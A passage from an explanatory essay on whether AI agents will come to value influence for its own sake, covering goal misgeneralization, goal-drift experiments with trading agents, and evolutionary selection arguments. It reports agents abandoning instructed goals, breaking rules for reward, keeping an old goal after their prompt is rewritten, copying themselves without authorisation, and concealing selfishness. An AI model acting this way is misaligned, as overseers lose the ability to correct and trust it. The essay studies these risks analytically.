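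Under this rule, repetition alone therefore produces only a temporary attachment. The attachment can last if the agent stops learning or never meets a situation where the means is useless. It can also last if getting money becomes rewarding in itself, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because each gain then keeps the score high. They point out that goals can drift only in agents that keep adapting after training, as they expect useful AI systems to do. But continued adaptation also gives an agent more chances to unlearn an attachment.

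### Why influence might be the means that sticks

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect intrinsification to favor influence. AI systems are more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward, and many real-world tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. For example, money and other people's cooperation help with most tasks, while a password or a recipe helps with only a few. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right that influence is useful for almost any goal, influence will also accompany success more regularly than most other means.

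However, if developers reward the right things, the goal they intended should also correlate with reward. The same paper allows that a system may learn several goals at once, some intended and some not. Such a system would value influence partly for its own sake.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed an agent pursuing a means as if it were an end. They trained it in mazes with keys and chests and rewarded it only for opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in a corner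 of the screen.

This agent learned to go after keys during training and kept doing so afterward. It had no chance to unlearn this because it never saw the test mazes until training was over. In another of their games, the coin that gave the reward was always at the far end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. So a few cases in which influence does no good might be enough to stop an agent from valuing it for its own sake.

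Language models may have a similar weakness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a maze test in which a key affected an agent's behaviour even when there was no door for it to open.

A limited agent may even achieve more of the true goal by valuing a means to it for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work finding that agents with little experience or computing power often do better if they learn to pursue a substitute that is easier to follow. Animals, for instance, evolved to want food, although evolution selects for leaving descendants. Such a substitute can stop serving the true goal when circumstances change.

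### How a small error can replace the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding a means even slightly can make an agent stop pursuing the end altogether. Their agent moves between three states. In the common state, it receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave for the instrumental state, where its reward is −1 per step. It can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely or move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

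Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the large reward is 100. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 2. Under this mistaken reward, going round earns 102 every 102 steps, or 1 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 2 per step, so the agent stays there forever. By the designer's real standard, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

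Mistakes of this kind can arise when an AI system learns what to value from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or only want to be healthy. Common learning methods assume that people choose what they find rewarding now, but people also choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of far-sighted choice, such a method learns a state's usefulness as if it were the state's reward. They also describe an agent trained on such a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It was supposed to use a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

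The result depends on an end the agent can reach only rarely and a means it can hold continually. Influence seems to be such a means. A politician, for example, can pass a particular reform only once but can hold office for decades.

The proof concerns a system whose reward was wrong from the start, so it doesn't show an agent's values drifting. But a similar error could occur when an agent builds a successor. An agent that wants influence only for its projects will still choose influence repeatedly, and a successor that learns from those choices may come to want influence for its own sake. In the Price equation, this error would add to the transmission term, always in the direction of influence-seeking. The agent could avoid it by telling the successor what the influence was for, if it knows this and can express it accurately. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may get better at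 separating ends from means but may find it too difficult to separate them perfectly.

### Why the agent might not stop the change

An agent that noticed its goals changing would often have reason to stop the change, but Tomasik explains why this could be hard. One reason is that the agent's goals may be spread over many competing parts, with no overall utility function, so the agent can't protect them by guarding a single file. It could become more influence-seeking because some parts gained weight over others, even if no part changed.

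Software is also easy to edit. Tomasik thinks human values have been fairly stable in some respects partly because human brains are similar to one another and evolve slowly. A computer system's goals and design can change much faster, so, without vigorous efforts to protect them, he expects advanced AI to speed up goal drift.

Easy editing should also make changes easier to undo, but only if the agent or its operator restores everything that matters. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment on an agent running on the language model gpt-4.1-mini. The agent had a written description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this description with one that called for decisive answers with few caveats, and let the agent build up memories under it. Restoring the original description while keeping the memories did not bring back the original behaviour.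 The trait tested here is unrelated to influence, but the result fits Tomasik's point about goals spread over many parts.

Yudkowsky proposes to keep errors from adding up by proving each self-modification correct, but this may not be possible. Tomasik suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. The system would often have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself. He also doubts that having a person approve every major step would work, because the person might not understand what they were approving.

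In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak study mathematically which kinds of error get worse over time. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current goals. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that can make slightly worse choices than the best available. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it values a reward one step later only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. At the start, its choice has an expected value within ε of the best possible.

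They prove that by step *t*, self-modification can have reduced the agent's expected future value by as much as about

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so the agent can accept a large loss in the distant future while staying within ε of the best choice today. The loss can't exceed the most that the agent could ever earn.

For example, if γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the agent could earn at most 100. The possible loss is 0.1 at the start, 0.27 after 100 steps and 15 after 500, and after about 690 steps the agent could lose everything. If γ is 0.9999, so that the agent cares more about the future, the possible loss after 690 steps is only 0.11.

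Errors in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. Suppose it always chooses what its utility function rates best, but that function is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step. With γ at 0.99, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. Such an agent keeps acting on nearly correct knowledge and has no reason to adopt a change it expects to be harmful.

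These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The theorem also concerns only the size of the loss, which can be as large for an agent that ends up doing nothing as for one that ends up seeking power.

### Experiments in a simulated trading firm

Researchers have also tested whether language models keep to a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt, which contains an AI system's standing instructions, set the model's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one test, the model then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, without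 directly instructing it to switch.

The drift scale runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The models abandoned profit more readily than they adopted it, though the messages against profit may have been more persuasive. All the models drifted less when the prompt told them to ignore everything but their goal.

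Arike and colleagues designed a second test to look for early signs of intrinsification. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it had instructions to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund met a set condition, such as managing $5 billion, the agent had to notice this, go back to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 trading quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. In general, the models were worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

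To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying patterns in their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, the mechanism differs from the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Nothing had trained the models to find profit rewarding, and starting a new conversation would have removed the record they were copying.

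Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the tests with newer models. They gave the models the goal of maximising profit and pressed them for 30 steps to cut emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older one included for comparison, kept to the goal with only minor fluctuations. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved the portfolio even further from it.

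### The test in which a temporary goal had to end

In their goal-switching test, Menon and colleagues reversed the roles that Arike and colleagues had used, making emissions cuts the temporary means and profit the end. The agent first pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then had to notice by itself that a threshold had been passed and switch immediately to profit. The score covers the next 10 steps. For a fully invested portfolio, it is the fraction in the wrong stocks, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

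In the basic version, each agent continued from its own record. In the other version, GPT-4o-mini ran the emissions phase and the 10 steps after it, and then a newer model took over for 10 more steps. By then the switch to profit was overdue, so the newer model only had to recognise the current goal and repair the portfolio. The "thinking" models in the table reason in text before they act.

| Model | Own record, 16 steps | Own record, 32 steps | Reliably reached zero drift after takeover |
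|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Close to zero | Low drift | Yes, after 16 and 32 steps |
| GPT-5-mini | Close to zero | Low drift | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Close to zero | Low drift | Only after 16 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Close to zero | Low drift | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Close to zero | Marked drift | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Some drift | Marked drift | No |
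| Qwen3-235B | Some drift | Marked drift | No |

A longer emissions phase generally led to more drift, as a longer profit phase had in the earlier experiments. But most of the newer models recognised that the goal had changed. In the 32-step takeover, they consistently put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already had. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget. This behaviour looks more like a failure to carry out the new goal than a lasting desire to cut emissions.

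The result also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones after a temporary 30-step phase. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, every newer model recovered fully except Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may have done better because the choices were simpler, but one pair of goals may also have been easier to follow than the other.

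These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are a poor guide to today's strongest models. The contrast between the two situations is more informative, because a model that resisted 30 steps of direct pressure could still go wrong when it inherited another model's record.

### Instructed goals and final values

These trading and hospital tests measure whether a model follows a goal in its instructions. They can't show a lasting change in the model's ultimate goals, because nobody established what those were at the start. A model that moves from profit to low emissions might be acting on a preference it had already acquired in training. Arike and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend further work on goals that models acquire in training.

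A high drift score can also come from a misunderstanding. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks it already held, but followed its goal consistently when the prompt did. But confusion about such details probably doesn't explain all drift. When Arike and colleagues asked models to state their goal at the end of a run that combined goal switching with pressure, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a wrong one.

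Another of Menon and colleagues' tests shows that an agent can fail to follow new instructions while keeping its earlier goal. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as an agent that protected its goals would.

### Which way agents drift

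Even a real change in final values would matter here only if it made agents value influence more. So far, the experiments mostly show drift in other directions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave AI agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued for the opposite value. GPT-5 mini, told to put efficiency ahead of security, was breaking this instruction in every run by the ninth task. It showed little drift when the instruction favoured security. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, moved away from privacy when comments argued for usefulness.

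Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more easily towards values they already hold strongly. Influence might be one of these values if training had strongly reinforced it, but the researchers tested only values related to safety.

Agents that can rewrite their own stated values don't necessarily become more ruthless either. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation of 25 language-model agents in a world where access to water affects survival. In it, a ruthless character later adds a constraint in favour of others. The cause could be scarcity, repeated comparison with its original profile, or the helpfulness that developers train into models. The evidence comes from a few runs of one model, and what an agent writes about its values may differ from how it acts.

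The experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) are closer to intrinsification because the agents adapt to rewards after deployment. When agents repeatedly earned high rewards for breaking a rule they had been trained to follow, they stopped following it. This supports the claim that repeated reward can weaken earlier commitments. But an agent that breaks rules for the reward may still want only the reward, in which case it would stop breaking them if the reward stopped.

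A direct test would train an agent on many different tasks in which gaining influence helps, then make influence useless or counterproductive. Researchers would check whether the agent still sought it, including in new settings and after a chance to unlearn the habit. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) makes part of this comparison by varying how useful such behaviour is in seven simulated computer tasks. The models seldom broke the rules to pursue instrumental aims, and their behaviour depended on whether doing so would help. This looks more like treating those aims as means than as ends, though the tasks were short and measured only behaviour.

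How often agents stop valuing influence matters as much as how often they start. Suppose all holdings grow at the same rate, and in each period a fraction *a* of other agents, measured by holdings, come to value influence, while a fraction *b* of influence-valuers, measured the same way, stop valuing it. The influence-valuers' share of holdings settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), where the two flows cancel out. In the running example, the share stays at its starting level of 10% if *a* is 1% and *b* is 9%. If *b* is only 0.1%, the share eventually rises to about 91%. Drift alone can give influence-valuers most of the influence only if *b* is less than *a*.

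## The view that competition favours agents that already prize influence

Several writers expect influence-seeking values to become dominant through selection among agents, and most of them borrow their reasons from the theory of evolution.

### Lewontin's conditions and their use for AI

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe them in *The Selfish Machine?*: individuals differ in their bodies and behaviour, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who reproduce successfully tend to have offspring who do too. In 1985 he restated them more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity. In this form they can apply to firms or software as well as to animals.

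In the Price equation, the first two conditions keep the selection term from being zero. Without heredity, the transmission term cancels the change produced by selection. None of the conditions requires an individual agent's values to change.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection, because customers will want agents with different goals, developers will build new systems out of old ones, and some systems will spread more widely than others. He calls the heredity condition "retention" and points out that it doesn't require copying, only that each version resemble the one before.

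These conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks therefore needs a further premise, that selfish AI systems will do better than others. One reason he gives is that an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time and still gain an advantage on the few occasions when breaking it helps. Another is that people will switch off a system that is easy to remove sooner than one a business can't run without. He also expects competition to push firms and armies into letting their AI systems make more decisions with less checking. He thinks selection could act very quickly, since a generation of software may last only minutes.

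However, extra options are not always an advantage. Others may refuse to deal with an agent that is free to cheat, as Bostrom's example of an agent that visibly values keeping promises suggests. Hendrycks's first reason works best where nobody can tell which agents are free to cheat.

### What other values cost

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while causing the "gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about". Play, art and friendship take time and resources. They may once have given people an evolutionary advantage that made up for this, for instance by showing others that a person was healthy and clever. Digital minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources, and then minds that only worked would grow faster than minds that also played. In another of Bostrom's scenarios,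 minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left. That outcome would be as bad for art and friendship, but the winners might not value anything, including influence.

The growth rates in the worked example could arise from such costs. Suppose everyone earns a 10% return each period. Influence-valuers reinvest all of it, while the others spend half on art and so grow by 5%. After 95 periods, the others' share has fallen from 90% to about 10%, but their holdings have grown from 90 units to about 9,300, and they spend about a hundred times as much on art as they did at the start. If the total had been fixed at 100 units, the same fall in share would have left them with about 10 units. A shrinking share therefore threatens elimination mainly when resources stop growing, or when the larger agents use their influence against the smaller ones.

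Bostrom argues that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which minds do best, perhaps by taxing agents that only work and subsidising the others.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that, after enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and abstractly value having more descendants. Evolution has so far favoured people who behaved in ways that left many descendants, but through a jumble of habits and desires that people poorly understand. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in circumstances its ancestors never met. Since descendants are a form of influence, valuing them in this way would be a case of valuing influence for its own sake.

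He expects this under almost any institutions. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour those who please the mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who please it. In both cases obedience is a means of leaving descendants. Someone who builds a bridge for everyone at the expense of their own successors does some good now, but makes people with that tendency rarer later.

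Hanson sees no escape except to stop evolution or nearly stop it. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the resulting stasis could bring slow decay. In a note added later, he allows that many equilibria may be possible, and that in some the agents that reproduce most would also serve other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

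Hanson predicts that selection will spread an abstract desire for descendants, but selection can do so only after some mind has that desire. A mutation, a designer or a process such as intrinsification must produce the first cases, which belong to the transmission term in the Price equation.

### Civilisations that spread through space

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies the argument to space colonisation. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilisations and AI systems that control the most territory should tend to hold the more expansionist ones. For instance, agents who value expansion for its own sake will probably colonise more than agents who regard settlement as pollution.

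Selection could act within a civilisation or between civilisations. For selection within a civilisation, the thesis cites Hanson's 1998 argument about colonists far from home, where nobody owns the places ahead. Hanson expected that those in front would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". The fastest colonists of one wave would found most of the settlements from which the next wave sets out, so the effect would build up with each wave. If a civilisation fixes its values early, this can't happen, and only competition with other civilisations remains. If values stay open, the thesis treats selection within a civilisation as far more important than selection between civilisations, because it has much more variety to act on.

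It is unclear how much expansionist values would gain from competition. One commenter on the thesis thinks the effect within our own civilisation is fairly weak, since the people competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. Another points out that with good enough engines, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at almost the speed of light. If two civilisations spread evenly in all directions for the same length of time, their territories are proportional to the cubes of their speeds. A civilisation travelling at 99% of the speed of light would therefore end up with only about a third more territory than one travelling at 90%, while one travelling at 50% would end up with eight times as much as one travelling at 25%.

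A third commenter suggests that the number of routes to advanced technology also matters. If every route required something that certain values forbid, such as running programs that suffer, civilisations with those values would fall behind even if they were eager to expand. If there were many routes, they could take one that avoided the forbidden step.

The thesis covers civilisations that value expansion for its own sake and those that value it only as a means. Agents with other aims might colonise first and pursue those aims later, which would reduce the advantage of wanting territory for its own sake.

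### Why corporations may not evolve

Faster growth spreads a value only if successors keep it. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that corporations fail this condition, even though they compete, sometimes die and occasionally found new companies. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied when the firm creates an offshoot. If firms hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations back, anything that selection achieved before then has been lost. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage therefore lasts long enough to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example.

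Bankruptcy does remove incompetent firms, so the firms we see are more competent than they would otherwise be. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, which contains few stars that burn out soon after forming. Later stars don't burn longer as a result, because they inherit nothing from the survivors.

The worked example shows how faithful succession has to be. Keep its growth rates of 10% and 5%, and suppose that in each period a fixed fraction of the influence-valuers' holdings passes to successors who don't value influence for its own sake, and that nobody changes in the other direction:

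| Fraction lost at each succession period | Long-run share of influence-valuers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 4.1% | about 10% |
| above about 4.5% | 0% |

A firm that replaces its chief executive every ten years, with an even chance that the new one lacks the old one's ambition, has on average about a 5% chance of losing that ambition each year. If a period is a year, influence-seeking would then die out among such firms, even though those that seek influence grow twice as fast as those that don't.

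Boudry and Friederich also note that companies borrow ideas from rivals as well as from their own predecessors, which tangles lines of descent and somewhat weakens selection. A firm that adopts a rival's practices may keep its own aims, but if it adopts the rival's aims too, the spread of those aims belongs in the transmission term.

Yudkowsky is mainly explaining why competition alone doesn't design complex firms, and his conditions include the frequent birth of new individuals. Influence can shift between agents under much weaker conditions. A commenter on his essay replies that one round of selection among existing types may be enough, as when colonisers who were rare at the start come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex. A long-lived owner can also gain on others for decades without successors.

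The argument is also less reassuring about software, which people can copy almost perfectly. Yudkowsky endorses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of tiny self-copying machines so that a single error would scramble the instructions completely. Nearly all the machines would then be identical, so selection would have almost no variation to act on. But AI systems that differ from the start would have the heredity that corporations lack if they could protect their values by the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

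### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that domestic animals meet them too. Dogs vary in temperament, inherit it from their parents, and have more or fewer puppies because of it. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

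They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and selection blind if no intelligent agent directs it. They think Hendrycks shifts from one meaning of natural selection to another, because his conditions also cover breeding, but the selfishness he expects is typical of creatures that evolved blindly. In their view, developers still decide which AI systems to build, release and abandon, and will try to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful.

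This objection concerns the sign of the selection term. Suppose the holdings of agents that value influence grow by 10% each period, and developers then find and delete 6% of those holdings. Their growth factor falls from 1.10 to about 1.03, below the other agents' 1.05, so their share shrinks. Selection now favours the other agents, even though no agent's values have changed.

Market competition might undermine this control if firms cut corners to get ahead. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under competition because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power.

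Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from these technologies, since it has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every way it could fail, and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they see no reason why either problem should reward selfishness in particular. For most of history, breeders domesticated animals without understanding genetics. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

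Concealment is a harder problem for the comparison with breeding. A breeder can see a dog bite, but an AI system that wants influence may behave well until it no longer needs to. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates the trait from nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that selection spreads a trait some systems have acquired in another way, such as through a mistake in training. If developers can't recognise those systems, they can't remove them, and may even favour them if those systems are also the most useful.

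Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. Blind selection could then produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Domesticated animals that escape human control similarly "go feral", and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, notes that domestication "is not always a one-way process". Even without human supervision, Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent AI systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. But agents that planned their development separately could still compete with one another, and those that planned for growth could outgrow the rest.

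### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They say selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

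This distinction closely resembles the one between domestic and feral animals, but the three find that comparison too comforting. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections at length. They argue that farmers bred animals and crops for traits that hardly affected human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that has kept humans in charge. When anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users decide which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, later users may select for addictiveness, the ability to get past filters or skill in attacking others.

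Boudry published his response in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and submitted a condensed version to PNAS as a comment. In the essay, he argues that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. He adds that many of those who select AI systems are still breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences produced many different crops and dogs, so a variety of users should make it less likely that all AI systems end up with the same selfish character. A system bred to be addictive may do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from human aims.

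The chess example is weak, because skill at chess gives a program no way to affect who copies it. The point about many breeders is stronger, though it assumes that their different preferences don't all reward the same trait. If influence is useful for almost any task, users who want different things from their AI systems might all favour the ones that are good at gaining it.

The two sides also disagree about current methods. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves and the best versions produce new ones. Boudry objects that success in this system depends largely on coding tests that humans chose. Humans therefore still set the standard by which some versions leave more descendants.

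In *Reply to Boudry*, dated 2 July and published in PNAS together with Boudry's comment, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) repeat that breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but say the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulation before the danger is certain, because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

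In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have nearly always judged by outward behaviour. He also distinguishes real deception from its appearance. A moth leaves more offspring when its deceptive wing markings fool a bird, but he argues that a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools a user. That would no longer be true if people kept and copied the models that had misled them, so his argument relies on developers noticing deception and training it away.

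By this point both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, that it differs from breeding, and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks such a release will probably happen one day, by accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting down the feral ones. Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic about attempts at control. In a passage that Boudry quotes and accepts, they compare such attempts to antibiotics, because any measure that doesn't work perfectly favours the variants that can evade it.

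The main disagreement is over how near the ecosystem scenario is. Evidence that a system can copy itself doesn't settle this, because a single copy that someone deletes the next day leaves no descendants. The deciding fact would be whether some population of AI agents now persists and spreads because of its own traits, in ways that no human has chosen or can easily stop. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list properties that investigators could check:

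- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variants by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, market success or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots

People who hold this view also want developers to record which earlier version each new version of an agent came from. These records would help to measure both terms of the Price equation, provided that someone also identified each version's values.

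### Selfish behaviour and wanting influence

An agent can behave selfishly without valuing influence for its own sake. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. One of his examples is a male lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals and so leaves more cubs of its own, which it can do without wanting descendants. Boudry and Friederich add that biologists who speak of "selfish genes" are using a metaphor, and that such genes can produce animals that help others.

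Selection for an outcome does not always produce agents that want that outcome. Our ancestors were unusually successful at leaving descendants, but Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that evolution gave them separate desires, such as a taste for fatty food and sex, rather than an explicit wish for offspring. As a result, people who want sex but not children use contraception. AI systems that had survived a long competition might similarly want many particular things that used to bring influence, and lose interest in influence once they could get those things without it.

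Hanson expects that gap to close, because a mind that directly wants descendants can adapt its methods when circumstances change. The gap is more likely to close in a world that changes often than in a stable one, where narrower desires may work just as well. Closing it also requires that wanting influence as an end leads to more growth than wanting it as a means, since selection can act on a difference in values only if that difference affects behaviour.

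## The view that far-sighted agents compete equally well whatever they value

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that far-sighted agents' ultimate goals don't affect how fast they gain influence. Any agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers now, whatever it hopes to do later.

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of themselves. The first will put off making people happy and gather resources just as eagerly as the second, or join with others to stop the second's expansion, so that they still have a reasonable share to spend on happy people in the end.

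According to this argument, selection favours patience. Patient investors consume less of their returns and end up with more of the wealth. People who care about later generations may have more children in order to influence those generations. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. Wishes about one's own near future gradually lose influence to wishes about society over the longest periods.

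Christiano concluded that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present. This conclusion also depends on the values people start with, because patient altruists, patient zealots and patient seekers of power should all keep pace with one another. Christiano thought that most of what people want for the distant future is fairly altruistic.

### A worked example of patience

Suppose two agents start with equal holdings and earn 5% a period. The first values influence for its own sake and reinvests everything. The second values art and spends 1% of its holdings on it each period, so it grows by 4%. After *n* periods the first agent holds (1.05/1.04)^*n* times as much as the second. After about 240 periods it holds ten times as much, or 91% of the total.

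If the second agent postpones its spending, both agents grow by 5% per period, so the covariance between growth and values is zero. Each holds about 122,000 units after 240 periods, whereas an agent that spent on art as it went would have spent about 3,100 units and have about 12,200 left. Waiting gives the agent about eight times as much to spend on art in total, which is better if it cares as much about art in period 240 as in period 1.

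However, the second agent keeps up only until it begins to spend resources on art. If the two are still competing then, it falls behind just as it would have at the start. Postponing therefore protects the agent from being selected against only if it can eventually spend without endangering its position, and if it has to wait forever, it gets no art.

When only some agents are patient, selection acts for a while and then stops. In the earlier population, influence-valuers held 10 units and others held 90. Suppose patient agents hold 45 of those 90 units and grow by 5%, like the influence-valuers, while the rest spend and grow by 4%. As the spenders' share shrinks towards zero, the influence-valuers' share rises from 10% towards 10/55, or 18%. If the patient agents had started with only 1 unit, it would have risen towards 10/11, or 91%. The final mix depends on how much influence patient agents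 with other aims have at the start.

### Why history looks different

Christiano offers two explanations for why evolution has not filled the world with patient planners of every kind. The first is that animals, including people, rarely choose actions by reasoning back from a distant goal. They follow drives and habits aimed at more immediate goals, so the animals that multiplied were those whose drives happened to make them multiply. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that would expand only as a means struggle to do so without compromising their values. He therefore accepts that wanting growth as an end can be an advantage among short-sighted agents.

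His other explanation is that people copy their values badly. They can extend their influence only through children, staff and followers, who have values of their own. A foundation that keeps hiring for generations slowly takes on the values of the people available to hire. Far-sighted devotion to a particular goal has therefore not been passed on reliably enough for selection to favor it. People also have less reason to be patient and save money if they expect their heirs to spend it on something else. Christiano expected machine intelligence to change this by letting each generation choose the values of the next.

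In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the forecast depends on several unstated assumptions. People would have to build far-sighted systems with stable values before much more evolution happens, and give them the altruistic values people still have by then. Those systems would also have to survive among more short-sighted competitors.

Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the move to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle this well, but did not put the chance as high as 90%. He thought short-sighted competitors would lose in the long run unless they won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Wei Dai replied that the stable systems people can build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one could last without rivals. This reply does not refute the argument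 about patience, but it means the agents that argument describes may never come to dominate.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

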